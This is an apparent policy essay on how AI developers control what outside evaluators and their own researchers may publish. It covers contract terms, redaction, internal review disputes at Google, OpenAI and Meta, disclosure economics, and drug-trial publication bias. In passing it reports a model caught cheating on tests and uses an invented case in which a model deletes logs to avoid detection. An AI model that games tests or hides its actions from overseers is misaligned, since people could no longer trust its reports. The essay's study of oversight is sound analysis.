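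The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but have no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator. Other laws may protect an evaluator who gives such a warning, but the evaluator would have to find that out before speaking.

### What other developers allow

The Future of Life Institute listed the publication terms of eight developers in November 2025. Most of its information came from the companies' own answers, and the institute did not publish the underlying contracts. Some evaluators have since disclosed newer terms.

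METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report and could only decide which of their non-public information METR could include. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length the terms that OpenAI agreed to with Apollo in November 2026. The table also includes the terms that Anthropic announced for METR in October 2026, as NDTV reported them.

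| Developer | Terms listed in November 2025 | Terms of later evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | METR's pilot: no approval of the report. METR, October 2026: narrow redactions, no veto over findings on risks and incidents |
| OpenAI | Evaluators may freely publish tests of the released model, but need approval for earlier results | METR's pilot: no approval of the report. METR on GPT-5.6 Sol: approval of the whole text. Apollo, November 2026: redaction of confidential information |
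| Google DeepMind | No right to publish stated | METR's pilot: no approval of the report |
| Meta | None mentioned | METR's pilot: no approval of the report |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | None known |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | None known |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the least restrictive terms in the 2025 column. But the only evaluator it named was a research academy under China's industry ministry, so its terms are weak evidence of how it would treat an independent critic. xAI's terms may be out of date, because xAI was not one of the five companies that answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

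Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, then gave their analyses and raw data to the company. Its staff rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. If the staff rated a result as minor, a tester who considered it alarming had no stated right to publish that opinion.

OpenAI told the institute that it has the "final say" over what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators its summaries of their work before publication. Having the final say is reasonable for a company's own document, as long as the evaluator can publish a separate report. OpenAI did not select a stronger option in the survey, in which the company promises in advance to print the evaluator's report in full.

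Terms can differ even within one programme, so readers can't assume that one evaluator's terms apply to another. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could dictate different terms to each. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. According to thezvi, Transluce, a research lab that will examine OpenAI's tests for misalignment, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators need different access for different subjects, but that doesn't explain why their right to publish should differ.

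### Comment, correction, redaction and approval

A right to comment is the weakest form of control, because the company can respond to a draft but the evaluator decides what to change. METR sent the companies in its pilot a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice rather than a request for approval. METR then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

Informal pressure can also affect what an evaluator reports. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies affected some of its decisions in the pilot. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any careful evaluator would leave out claims it couldn't defend, but a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would have wanted the comparisons.

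A right to correct facts lets the company insist on changes. In the invented case, OpenAI might explain that the deleted entries were temporary files the model had permission to remove. If that is true, the evaluator should correct the report. But if the proof is in a document the evaluator can't see, the evaluator has to take OpenAI's word for it. A company could also call an unwelcome interpretation a factual error. If the company decides what counts as an error, its right to correct facts can become a right to approve the report.

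Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar rule for conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true remark by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That makes refusing less attractive to OpenAI, because readers will wonder why it refused.

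A right to redact named categories lets the company remove only those kinds of material, so the protection depends on how the contract defines them. If a contract allowed OpenAI to redact "confidential information" as the 2025 excerpts define it, OpenAI could remove the entire report, because that definition covers all of the evaluator's work product. Under Apollo's terms, which are better, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

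The word "simply" still leaves some room for abuse, because embarrassing passages often contain some technical detail. Redaction can also leave a conclusion in place without the evidence for it. One forecast in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on assumptions about how quickly OpenAI's models would improve. The only support the report gives for these assumptions is that OpenAI "shared confidential information" related to them. METR may have had good grounds for its forecast, but readers can't judge them.

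A company has the most control over a report when the whole text needs its approval. It can refuse, ask for a milder conclusion in exchange for approval, or never reply. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's reports on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the Sol report only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

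OpenAI appears to have used this power with some restraint. It approved the Sol report even though METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. But this evidence comes from a report that OpenAI allowed. An informal understanding is also most likely to fail when a finding could disrupt a launch or cause legal trouble, which is when the public most needs the report.

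A company can also have something close to a veto without any right to approve the text. In METR's pilot, each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that approval, so a company that disliked its report could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. METR names four companies that stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others left.

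### How redaction statements work

The redaction statement in METR's pilot report gives the same assurance as the one on the Hugging Face report, but for all four companies. When a company removes something important, METR can qualify the statement or mark the gap in the text.

A list of what the company removed is more useful than a general assurance, because readers can judge for themselves whether the omissions matter. In a forum comment about METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He added that none affected METR's conclusions. A reader interested in whether the model deceives people might still care more about the missing reasoning than METR did.

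The evaluator has to decide which redactions are important. METR acknowledges that the companies in its pilot removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not qualify its statement to reflect these redactions. It also says it had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. Each redaction might be minor on its own, but a reader who saw all the removed details might find the argument much stronger or weaker.

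A true redaction statement can also mislead if the evaluator has changed its conclusions to fit the evidence it may publish. In the invented case, the evaluator's draft concludes that the model deletes logs to hide its mistakes. OpenAI removes the 40 chains of thought as confidential. Without publishable evidence of the motive, the evaluator now concludes only that the model deletes logs in 3% of runs. It can truthfully state that OpenAI removed nothing important to this conclusion, although the redaction hid the most worrying part of the finding. To prevent this, the evaluator should compare the redactions with the conclusions it reached before the company's review, and say whether any of those conclusions changed.

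Some contracts don't let evaluators publish any statement about the company's redactions. CNA reported that after a pilot review at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. If evaluators included a redaction statement whenever their contracts allowed it, readers would at least learn to be suspicious of reports without one.

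### Narrower clauses

OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside reports to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Both aims are legitimate. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check that reports don't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property. Evaluators also make mistakes, and a false claim that a model is dangerous could seriously harm a company. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after its review.

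But the company doesn't need to approve the whole text to achieve either aim. The contract could protect accuracy by giving the company a fixed period to comment, such as the week in METR's pilot. If they still disagree, the evaluator could publish its finding alongside the company's objection. The evaluator would have a strong incentive to correct real mistakes, because readers would see the company's explanation of them.

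Before testing begins, the two sides could list the categories of information that the company may redact to protect trade secrets. The list might include model weights, training methods and the amount of computing power used, but not how often the model misbehaves. The company would name the category for each cut, and a neutral expert who had read the full text would settle disputes by a deadline. The expert could also rule on any secrets the list missed, so the company wouldn't need a general right to cut whatever it considers sensitive.

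For findings that would help attackers, the contract could allow a delay before publication, as is done with security flaws. An early version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* said the company aimed to authorise disclosure of such flaws within 90 days. The contract could make such a limit binding and allow an extension only if the neutral expert agreed that publication was still dangerous.

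OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't give other companies an absolute veto over the flaws OpenAI finds in their software. OpenAI first reports a flaw privately and usually waits for the company's consent before going public, but it reserves the right to disclose without consent in certain circumstances. The comparison with evaluators isn't exact, because an evaluator depends on access that the developer chose to give, while OpenAI can find many of these flaws in software that it already uses or that anyone can read. The evaluator's dependence on that access is a good reason to protect the secrets the developer shared, but not to give the developer control over every result.

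Evaluators also need rights that the company can't withdraw case by case. If the company doesn't reply by the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish. The evaluator should always be able to disclose the terms of the review, the access it had, and the number and type of redactions. The existence of an unreleased model can be a legitimate secret, so the company could reasonably ask to delay disclosure until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever comes first.

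Under these clauses, OpenAI could remove the training details from the hypothetical report and perhaps the quotations from the chains of thought. The evaluator could still write that the model deleted logs in 3% of runs, that in two-thirds of those runs it apparently did so to avoid detection, and that OpenAI had removed the quotations.

Developers could respond by inviting fewer evaluators, since no contract can force them to take part. METR's pilot is some evidence against this, because four major developers joined it without a right to approve the public report. But they could still withhold any non-public information and withdraw without explanation. Their participation shows that developers will sometimes give up approval of the whole text, but not that they would accept a fixed list of redactions without the right to withdraw.

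## Internal review of research by the company's own staff

A developer's own researchers can study its unreleased models and logs without first negotiating a contract. But the company owns their work and can decide whether they publish it. They may also have more to lose in a dispute than an outside evaluator, because the people who delay a paper can influence its author's pay and promotion.

### How a paper leaves a company

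Companies review research in different ways, but a paper that relates to a product usually needs approval from the author's manager, the company's lawyers and communications staff, and the team that makes the product.

| Who | Proper purpose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Choose a useful question and check the results | Avoid questions that might annoy the company |
| Manager | Catch weak methods and set priorities | Demand ever more evidence for an unwelcome result, or refuse staff and data |
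| Lawyers | Protect personal data and trade secrets, and correct loose claims about liability | Remove a finding because a court or regulator could use it |
| Communications staff | Prevent misunderstandings in the press | Soften the wording until readers miss the problem |
| Product team | Correct mistakes about the product and fix security flaws before publication | Postpone the paper until after a launch |

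A paper can lose its main finding even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose researchers discover that their company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. Their manager asks for a larger sample. A lawyer replaces "the chatbot discriminates" with the measured difference in error rates, which is more precise. The communications staff move this result from the title to page five. The product team asks the researchers to wait for the next model. That model has a smaller gap, and the company publishes the paper as a report of an improvement. Each request is defensible, but people who relied on the older chatbot get no warning.

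After such experiences, researchers who expect months of argument over medical errors may study something else. They then never write a draft for the company to block, so a count of refusals would not include these cases.

### Google

Internal review became a public controversy in 2020, when Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases absorbed from training text. Gebru objected and left that December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

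Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held a critical paper to an unusual standard.

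Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added another review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules again. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. The embargo applied to generative AI work that the company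 considered strategic.

Google had a commercial motive for this. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as telling the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." An embargo serves this motive because a new method loses much of its commercial value once competitors have had time to discover it themselves.

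But the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competitors would learn little from such a comparison and could run it themselves, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it unless the paper also explained how Google built its model.

DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that research wouldn't have embarrassed Google, so reviewers may simply have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

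Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was updating its policies in ways that preserved its teams' ability to publish. That statement doesn't address the claim about unfavourable comparisons. But accounts from seven people at a large laboratory are better evidence that the procedure became stricter than of how often it blocked bad news.

### OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI was over economics. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left the company in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that his team's economic researchers moved under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage said people reviewed OpenAI's publications "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He was describing the combined burden of many reviewers, which can be heavy even if none of them is trying to hide anything.

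In December 2025, Wired reported a more serious allegation from four people close to the situation, who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two employees had left over the issue, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, now a researcher at METR, who wrote in an internal message that the economic research team had more or less become OpenAI's advocacy arm.

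OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since a team can take on more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results.

Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. A person responsible for the company's public image is a poor choice to oversee research that could damage it, regardless of how Lehane used his authority.

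OpenAI's later output doesn't settle the question. The company was still researching job losses in April 2026, when it published a study that put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term. But according to the study, reorganisation or growth was more likely than outright losses even in these jobs, Morningstar reported. OpenAI's economists may have found little cause for alarm. To detect a bias, an outsider would need a list of the studies they started as well as those OpenAI published.

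### Meta

The most detailed allegations concern Meta's research on social media and virtual reality, not its AI models. Jason Sattizahn was a researcher there from 2018 to 2024. In his *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee, he said that Meta had tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, told Congress in 2021 about the effects of its products on teenagers.

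According to Sattizahn, Meta assigned a lawyer to each researcher working on sensitive subjects, such as safety or young users. The lawyer had to approve the researcher's plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn also said that Meta restricted the questions and methods researchers could use, halted studies, edited findings and had recordings and notes destroyed, and that it had outside contractors store reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

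In one survey Sattizahn cites, 44% of VR users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. Of those, 47% of the women and 23% of the men reported anxiety or stress. He said that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know, and told him to describe the problems as common to the whole industry. If the survey covered only Meta's customers, it couldn't support that claim, so the change would have made the report less accurate.

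A careful reviewer could also have objected that a headline saying 44% of users had suffered harm might suggest something worse than rudeness, which was the most common complaint, reported by 39%. That would be a reason to list the types of harm separately, but not to drop the questions about distress, which would have shown how serious each type was.

Cayce Savage, who studied the safety of young users, told the same hearing that Meta had explicitly told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. If so, an audit of Meta's existing reports would not uncover those harms. Sattizahn also said that when his team learned that adults were asking children in Germany for sex acts and nude photos, Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

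Meta rejected the allegations about its VR research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. That figure is evidence against a total ban on such research, but it doesn't show how many proposals Meta refused or how much its lawyers changed the studies it approved.

### When lawyers review the research

Lawsuits against Meta have tested whether a company can keep its lawyers' role in research secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. If it covered everything a lawyer wrote about a study, a company could refuse to tell even a court why it had changed the findings. But the crime-fraud exception removes the protection if the client used the advice to further a crime or fraud.

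Much of the dispute concerned four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after litigation over teenagers' mental health had begun.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Superior Court, District of Columbia | The four documents are not privileged |
| January 2026 | Federal court, California | The same documents are privileged, but Meta must produce the earlier versions of the research |
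| January 2026 | Superior Court, Los Angeles | Advice on research and its publication is privileged unless the company destroys or conceals evidence |
| July 2026 | Court of Appeals, District of Columbia | Refuses to overturn the Superior Court's orders |
| August 2026 | Federal court, California | Lawyers' comments on ongoing research are generally business advice, so they are not privileged |

The first and harshest ruling is the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In it, Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work. Two documents concerned advice to cut passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. Another described efforts to block or redesign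 research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought this advice to obscure its liability. She explicitly did not decide whether Meta had acted on it. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

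The federal court in California accepted much of Meta's defence. As Berman explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026), the court found no destruction of evidence because versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In two of the documents, the researchers discussed changing a study proposal, but they did not make the change. In another, lawyers suggested changes to a slide deck, and the deck did change over time. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions, which it had kept but not handed over, and warned that the court's reasoning would fail if those versions did not exist.

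The two courts applied different legal standards, so they could both be right about the law. The Court of Appeals asked only whether the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding of fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so it didn't resolve the disagreement.

The federal solution helps people learn what a company knew, because comparing two drafts shows exactly what the company removed, even if its reason stays secret. But this works only when there is a first draft. If a lawyer persuades a company not to run a study, the lawyer's advice may be the only record that anyone proposed it.

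Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal case, went further in August 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were not protected because they mainly served a business purpose. She also said that a researcher could testify about the original version of a report even if a lawyer's instruction to change it was privileged. She planned to examine each communication separately, and ruled that one exhibit was privileged because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's opinion. She doubted that Sattizahn's work on VR was relevant to a case about social media.

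Business groups warn against weakening privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), written with a trade association for online businesses, argues that lawyers need to review drafts for language that an opponent could distort. An employee might present a guess as the company's conclusion or call a mistake "negligence" without knowing the word's legal meaning. If companies feared this advice would become public, they might stop asking for it.

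This is a good reason to protect the advice, but a weaker reason to let lawyers control the findings. A lawyer can ask a researcher to label a guess as a guess without asking them to remove the data behind it.

Disclosure can also discourage research. According to Sattizahn, Meta reacted to Haugen's disclosures by restricting what its researchers could study. A company that expects to hand over every unwelcome result has a reason to avoid research that might produce one. The right to see existing documents therefore works best when combined with a duty to measure certain harms.

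Four states took Meta to trial in the federal case in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that Meta's internal studies showed much higher rates of harm to young users than the company admitted publicly. Meta denied the states' allegations in court, as Ruwitch reported in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). It settled in the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing.

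Meta's teen social media settlement, which still needed the judge's approval, provides for an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says the auditor would have access to raw data, internal documents and communications. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) specifies that this covers only non-privileged material. If every message about research that includes a lawyer counts as legal advice, a company could keep much of its reasoning from an auditor by adding a lawyer to the conversation.

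### Telling secrecy from suppression

As with redactions to outside reports, the most useful sign of a company's motive is what its reviewers remove. A company that publishes its method but cuts the failure rate is probably protecting its reputation, unless criminals could exploit the failure.

Who holds the veto also matters. Engineers can judge whether a paragraph would help a competitor copy a model, while communications staff are better placed to judge whether it would make the company look bad. They can reasonably comment on a draft, but they have no obvious need for the power to stop it.

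Written reasons make these judgements easier to check. If a reviewer has to name the secret in each passage, somebody else can later ask whether it was already public. A reviewer who wants to bury a result will probably avoid writing the reasons down and give them by phone instead. Companies should also have someone other than a lawyer record the business reasons, so that an auditor can see them without a dispute over legal privilege.

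A company could test for bias by comparing how quickly reviewers approve favourable and unfavourable papers. Suppose nine of ten favourable papers are approved within a month, but only four of ten unfavourable ones are. If reviewers treated both kinds alike, a gap at least this large in favour of the favourable papers would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Some unfavourable papers may take longer because they describe security flaws, so the fairest comparison is between papers with equally sensitive technical content. The test also misses papers that researchers were afraid to write.

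If the aim is to protect competitive secrets, an embargo with a fixed end date is more suitable than one that reviewers can keep renewing. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would be reasonable for a new training method, but much harder to justify for a fault in a model that people are already using.

By these signs, the evidence of suppression is stronger at Meta than at DeepMind or OpenAI. The District of Columbia documents record advice to remove material because investigators could use it, a reason unrelated to competition. DeepMind's embargo looks mainly commercial, although the reported treatment of unfavourable comparisons doesn't. At OpenAI, the departures and the reporting line are worrying, but neither identifies a particular result that the company withheld.

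A good publication policy would set deadlines for reviewers as well as authors. The two-week rule that Dean cited required authors to submit early, but authors also need to know when they will get a decision. The company could promise a written answer within 30 days, for example, and an appeal to a panel that doesn't report to the product or communications teams. If nobody replied in time, the paper could go straight to the panel. Automatic publication would be riskier, because instructions for an attack could be published if a reviewer missed the deadline.

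The policy should also cover research proposals. In September 2025, a group of senators asked Meta for its procedures for reviewing them (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). If the company kept a confidential register of proposals, with the reason for each refusal and every version of the resulting papers, an auditor could see which questions it had decided not to study.

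## What missing and late reports do to the public record

A company that blocks a report hides its findings. If it blocks unfavourable reports more often than favourable ones, it also makes the public record too favourable, even when every published report is accurate.

Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments of AI models, of which 30 are unfavourable to the developers. Favourable assessments have a 90% chance of being published, and unfavourable ones 50%. On average, readers then see 63 favourable reports and 15 unfavourable ones, so 19% of published reports are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all assessments. Of the 22 unpublished reports, 15 are unfavourable, so a missing report has a 68% chance of being unfavourable.

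The table varies the two publication rates and leaves everything else the same.

| Favourable reports published | Unfavourable reports published | Reports readers see | Unfavourable share of these | Chance that a missing report is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 57 | 26% | 35% |
| 90% | 50% | 78 | 19% | 68% |
| 100% | 50% | 85 | 18% | 100% |
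| 90% | 10% | 66 | 5% | 79% |

The number of published reports is a poor measure of openness, because the ratio between the two publication rates matters more than the amount withheld. The odds that a published report is unfavourable equal the true odds, 30 to 70, multiplied by the publication rate for unfavourable reports and divided by the rate for favourable ones. If developers published half of each kind, readers would see fewer reports but in the right proportion. If they published every favourable report and half of the unfavourable ones, they would release 85 of the 100, but problems would look about 40% rarer than they are.

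Editing can add to the distortion. If developers also persuaded evaluators to soften five of the 15 unfavourable reports until they read as favourable, the visible share of unfavourable reports would fall from 19% to 13%.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a reason to expect companies could not hide bad news for long. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result is that if a company can prove any true claim about itself, it ends up revealing everything.

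Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Customers know that each developer knows its own score and could publish it at no cost. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, which brings the average of the rest down to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

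If customers treated a missing report from an AI developer as a bad one, the public would hardly need audit laws.

### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors don't know whether they have it.

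Suppose that only half of the developers in the example have run the safety test, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Developers with scores below about 41 now stay silent. Customers can't distinguish them from developers with no result, whose expected score is 50, so they value the whole silent group at about 41. Only 29% of the silent developers are hiding a result. If nine in ten developers had run the test, those with scores between 24 and 41 would publish as well.

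AI evaluation fits this explanation well. Most developers publish no list of the tests that they or outsiders have run, and in METR's pilot study a company could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer did not publish a bad result or never ran the test.

Developers can also have legitimate reasons not to disclose. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. An AI evaluation can contain such information if it describes a training method, and it can help criminals if it explains how to get past a safeguard. Suppose every developer has run the test, but publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points from its score. Developers scoring below 20 then stay silent.

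If customers knew how much a report would give away, they would still conclude that the developers who published nothing were the worst fifth. In practice only the developer knows this, so it can cite trade secrecy when it leaves something out to protect its reputation.

Unravelling also requires proof, and Dye's 1986 results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. If a developer that scored 20 could claim 80 without being caught, customers would ignore such claims, and a developer that really scored 80 would gain little by publishing its score. Customers cannot verify many of the safety measurements in system cards unless an outside evaluator has seen enough of the evidence to confirm them.

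Developers may not know which result their audience wants. A 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, a corporate law site at Columbia University, describes a firm that wants to show one level of earnings to investors and another to a tax authority. Similarly, a high score on a hacking test may attract security firms and alarm regulators. According to the post, this uncertainty doesn't stop unravelling by itself, because some firms still expect to gain more than others from disclosure. But a cautious developer might prefer to stay silent rather than risk the wrong audience reading the report first.

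One modest remedy for these failures is to announce that an evaluation took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such an announcement gives outsiders no information about what the evaluators found. That is right if the contract forbids publication whatever the result. But if the developer is free to publish the findings and doesn't, the announcement is more useful than the paper suggests, because the developer can no longer pretend there was no test.

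### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The best measurements of a publication filter come from medicine. American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must state in advance how they will analyse each trial, and later hand over the results and raw data. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never reach a journal.

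*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). The researchers identified 74 trials with 12,564 patients and searched for an article on each. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
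|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but only 51% of all the trials were. The missing trials reduced the visible share of unfavourable results from 49% to 27%, and 11 misleading articles reduced it further to 6%. Nine of those articles left out the result that the researchers had originally chosen as the main one, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

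Journal articles also overstated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The articles inflated the advantage by 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. The proportion of trials without published results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Doctors who used the journals to choose between two drugs could therefore have mistaken differences in the manufacturers' publication habits for differences in how well the drugs worked.

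When Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, every drug still beat the placebo, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions, so the problem isn't limited to antidepressants, but a collection of examples can't show how common it is.

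### Who could block a drug trial's results

To find out whether drug companies had the power to stop publication, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols, or advance plans, of 44 industry trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. The BMJ reported that they used Danish records because they could not get trial protocols in Britain. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve any article, or both. None of the resulting articles mentioned these or other limits on publication, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"*, a 2006 blog post about the study.

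*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) studied a larger group of trials from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of 647 protocols from 2000 to 2003, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of these let the company reject or at least review articles. The wording was often too vague to show whether the company could veto an article or only comment on it. Of 268 published articles, 197 did not mention the agreement, so readers usually had no warning of it. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors were free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contradicted this.

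These restrictions persisted into the 2010s. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to examine 42 Danish trials that ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication was restricted in 30 of them, including 29 of the 32 that companies fully sponsored. Sponsors could delay publication in 21 trials, and investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13. No consent form told patients about the restrictions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't share the details with readers.

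Institutions can sometimes refuse the worst terms. *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) describes a survey by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who asked 122 American medical schools what contracts they would accept and received 107 replies. *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reported that most schools no longer let sponsors suppress negative results, but many allowed other kinds of influence. Access to data was harder to secure. According to Duke Health, an earlier Duke University study found that the median medical centre guaranteed authors independent access to all the data from a multicentre trial in only 1% of its agreements.

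A contract that lets a company block an article doesn't show that the company did so. The contract studies show that many sponsors had the power to create a gap like the one Turner and colleagues found, but none of the studies links a missing antidepressant trial to a particular clause.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like drug companies, AI developers have a financial interest in the results, hold the data, and often have contracts that let them approve or redact reports. These conditions lead to selective reporting.

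No regulator holds a complete file on AI evaluations, so nobody can repeat Turner and colleagues' comparison for AI. The exaggeration in the antidepressant literature is evidence that selective reporting can greatly distort the public record, but it can't be used to estimate the bias in AI reports, which could be smaller or larger.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A safety test that finds no problem is as dull for a journal as a drug trial that finds no effect, but it is good news for the developer, while the failed trial is bad news for the drug company and gives it a reason not to publish. An academic who breaks a chatbot's safeguards has a more publishable paper than one who tries and fails. Independent research on released models may therefore exaggerate how often those models fail, while developers' reports on unreleased models understate it. Averaging the results won't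 cancel the errors, because the two groups test different models in different ways.

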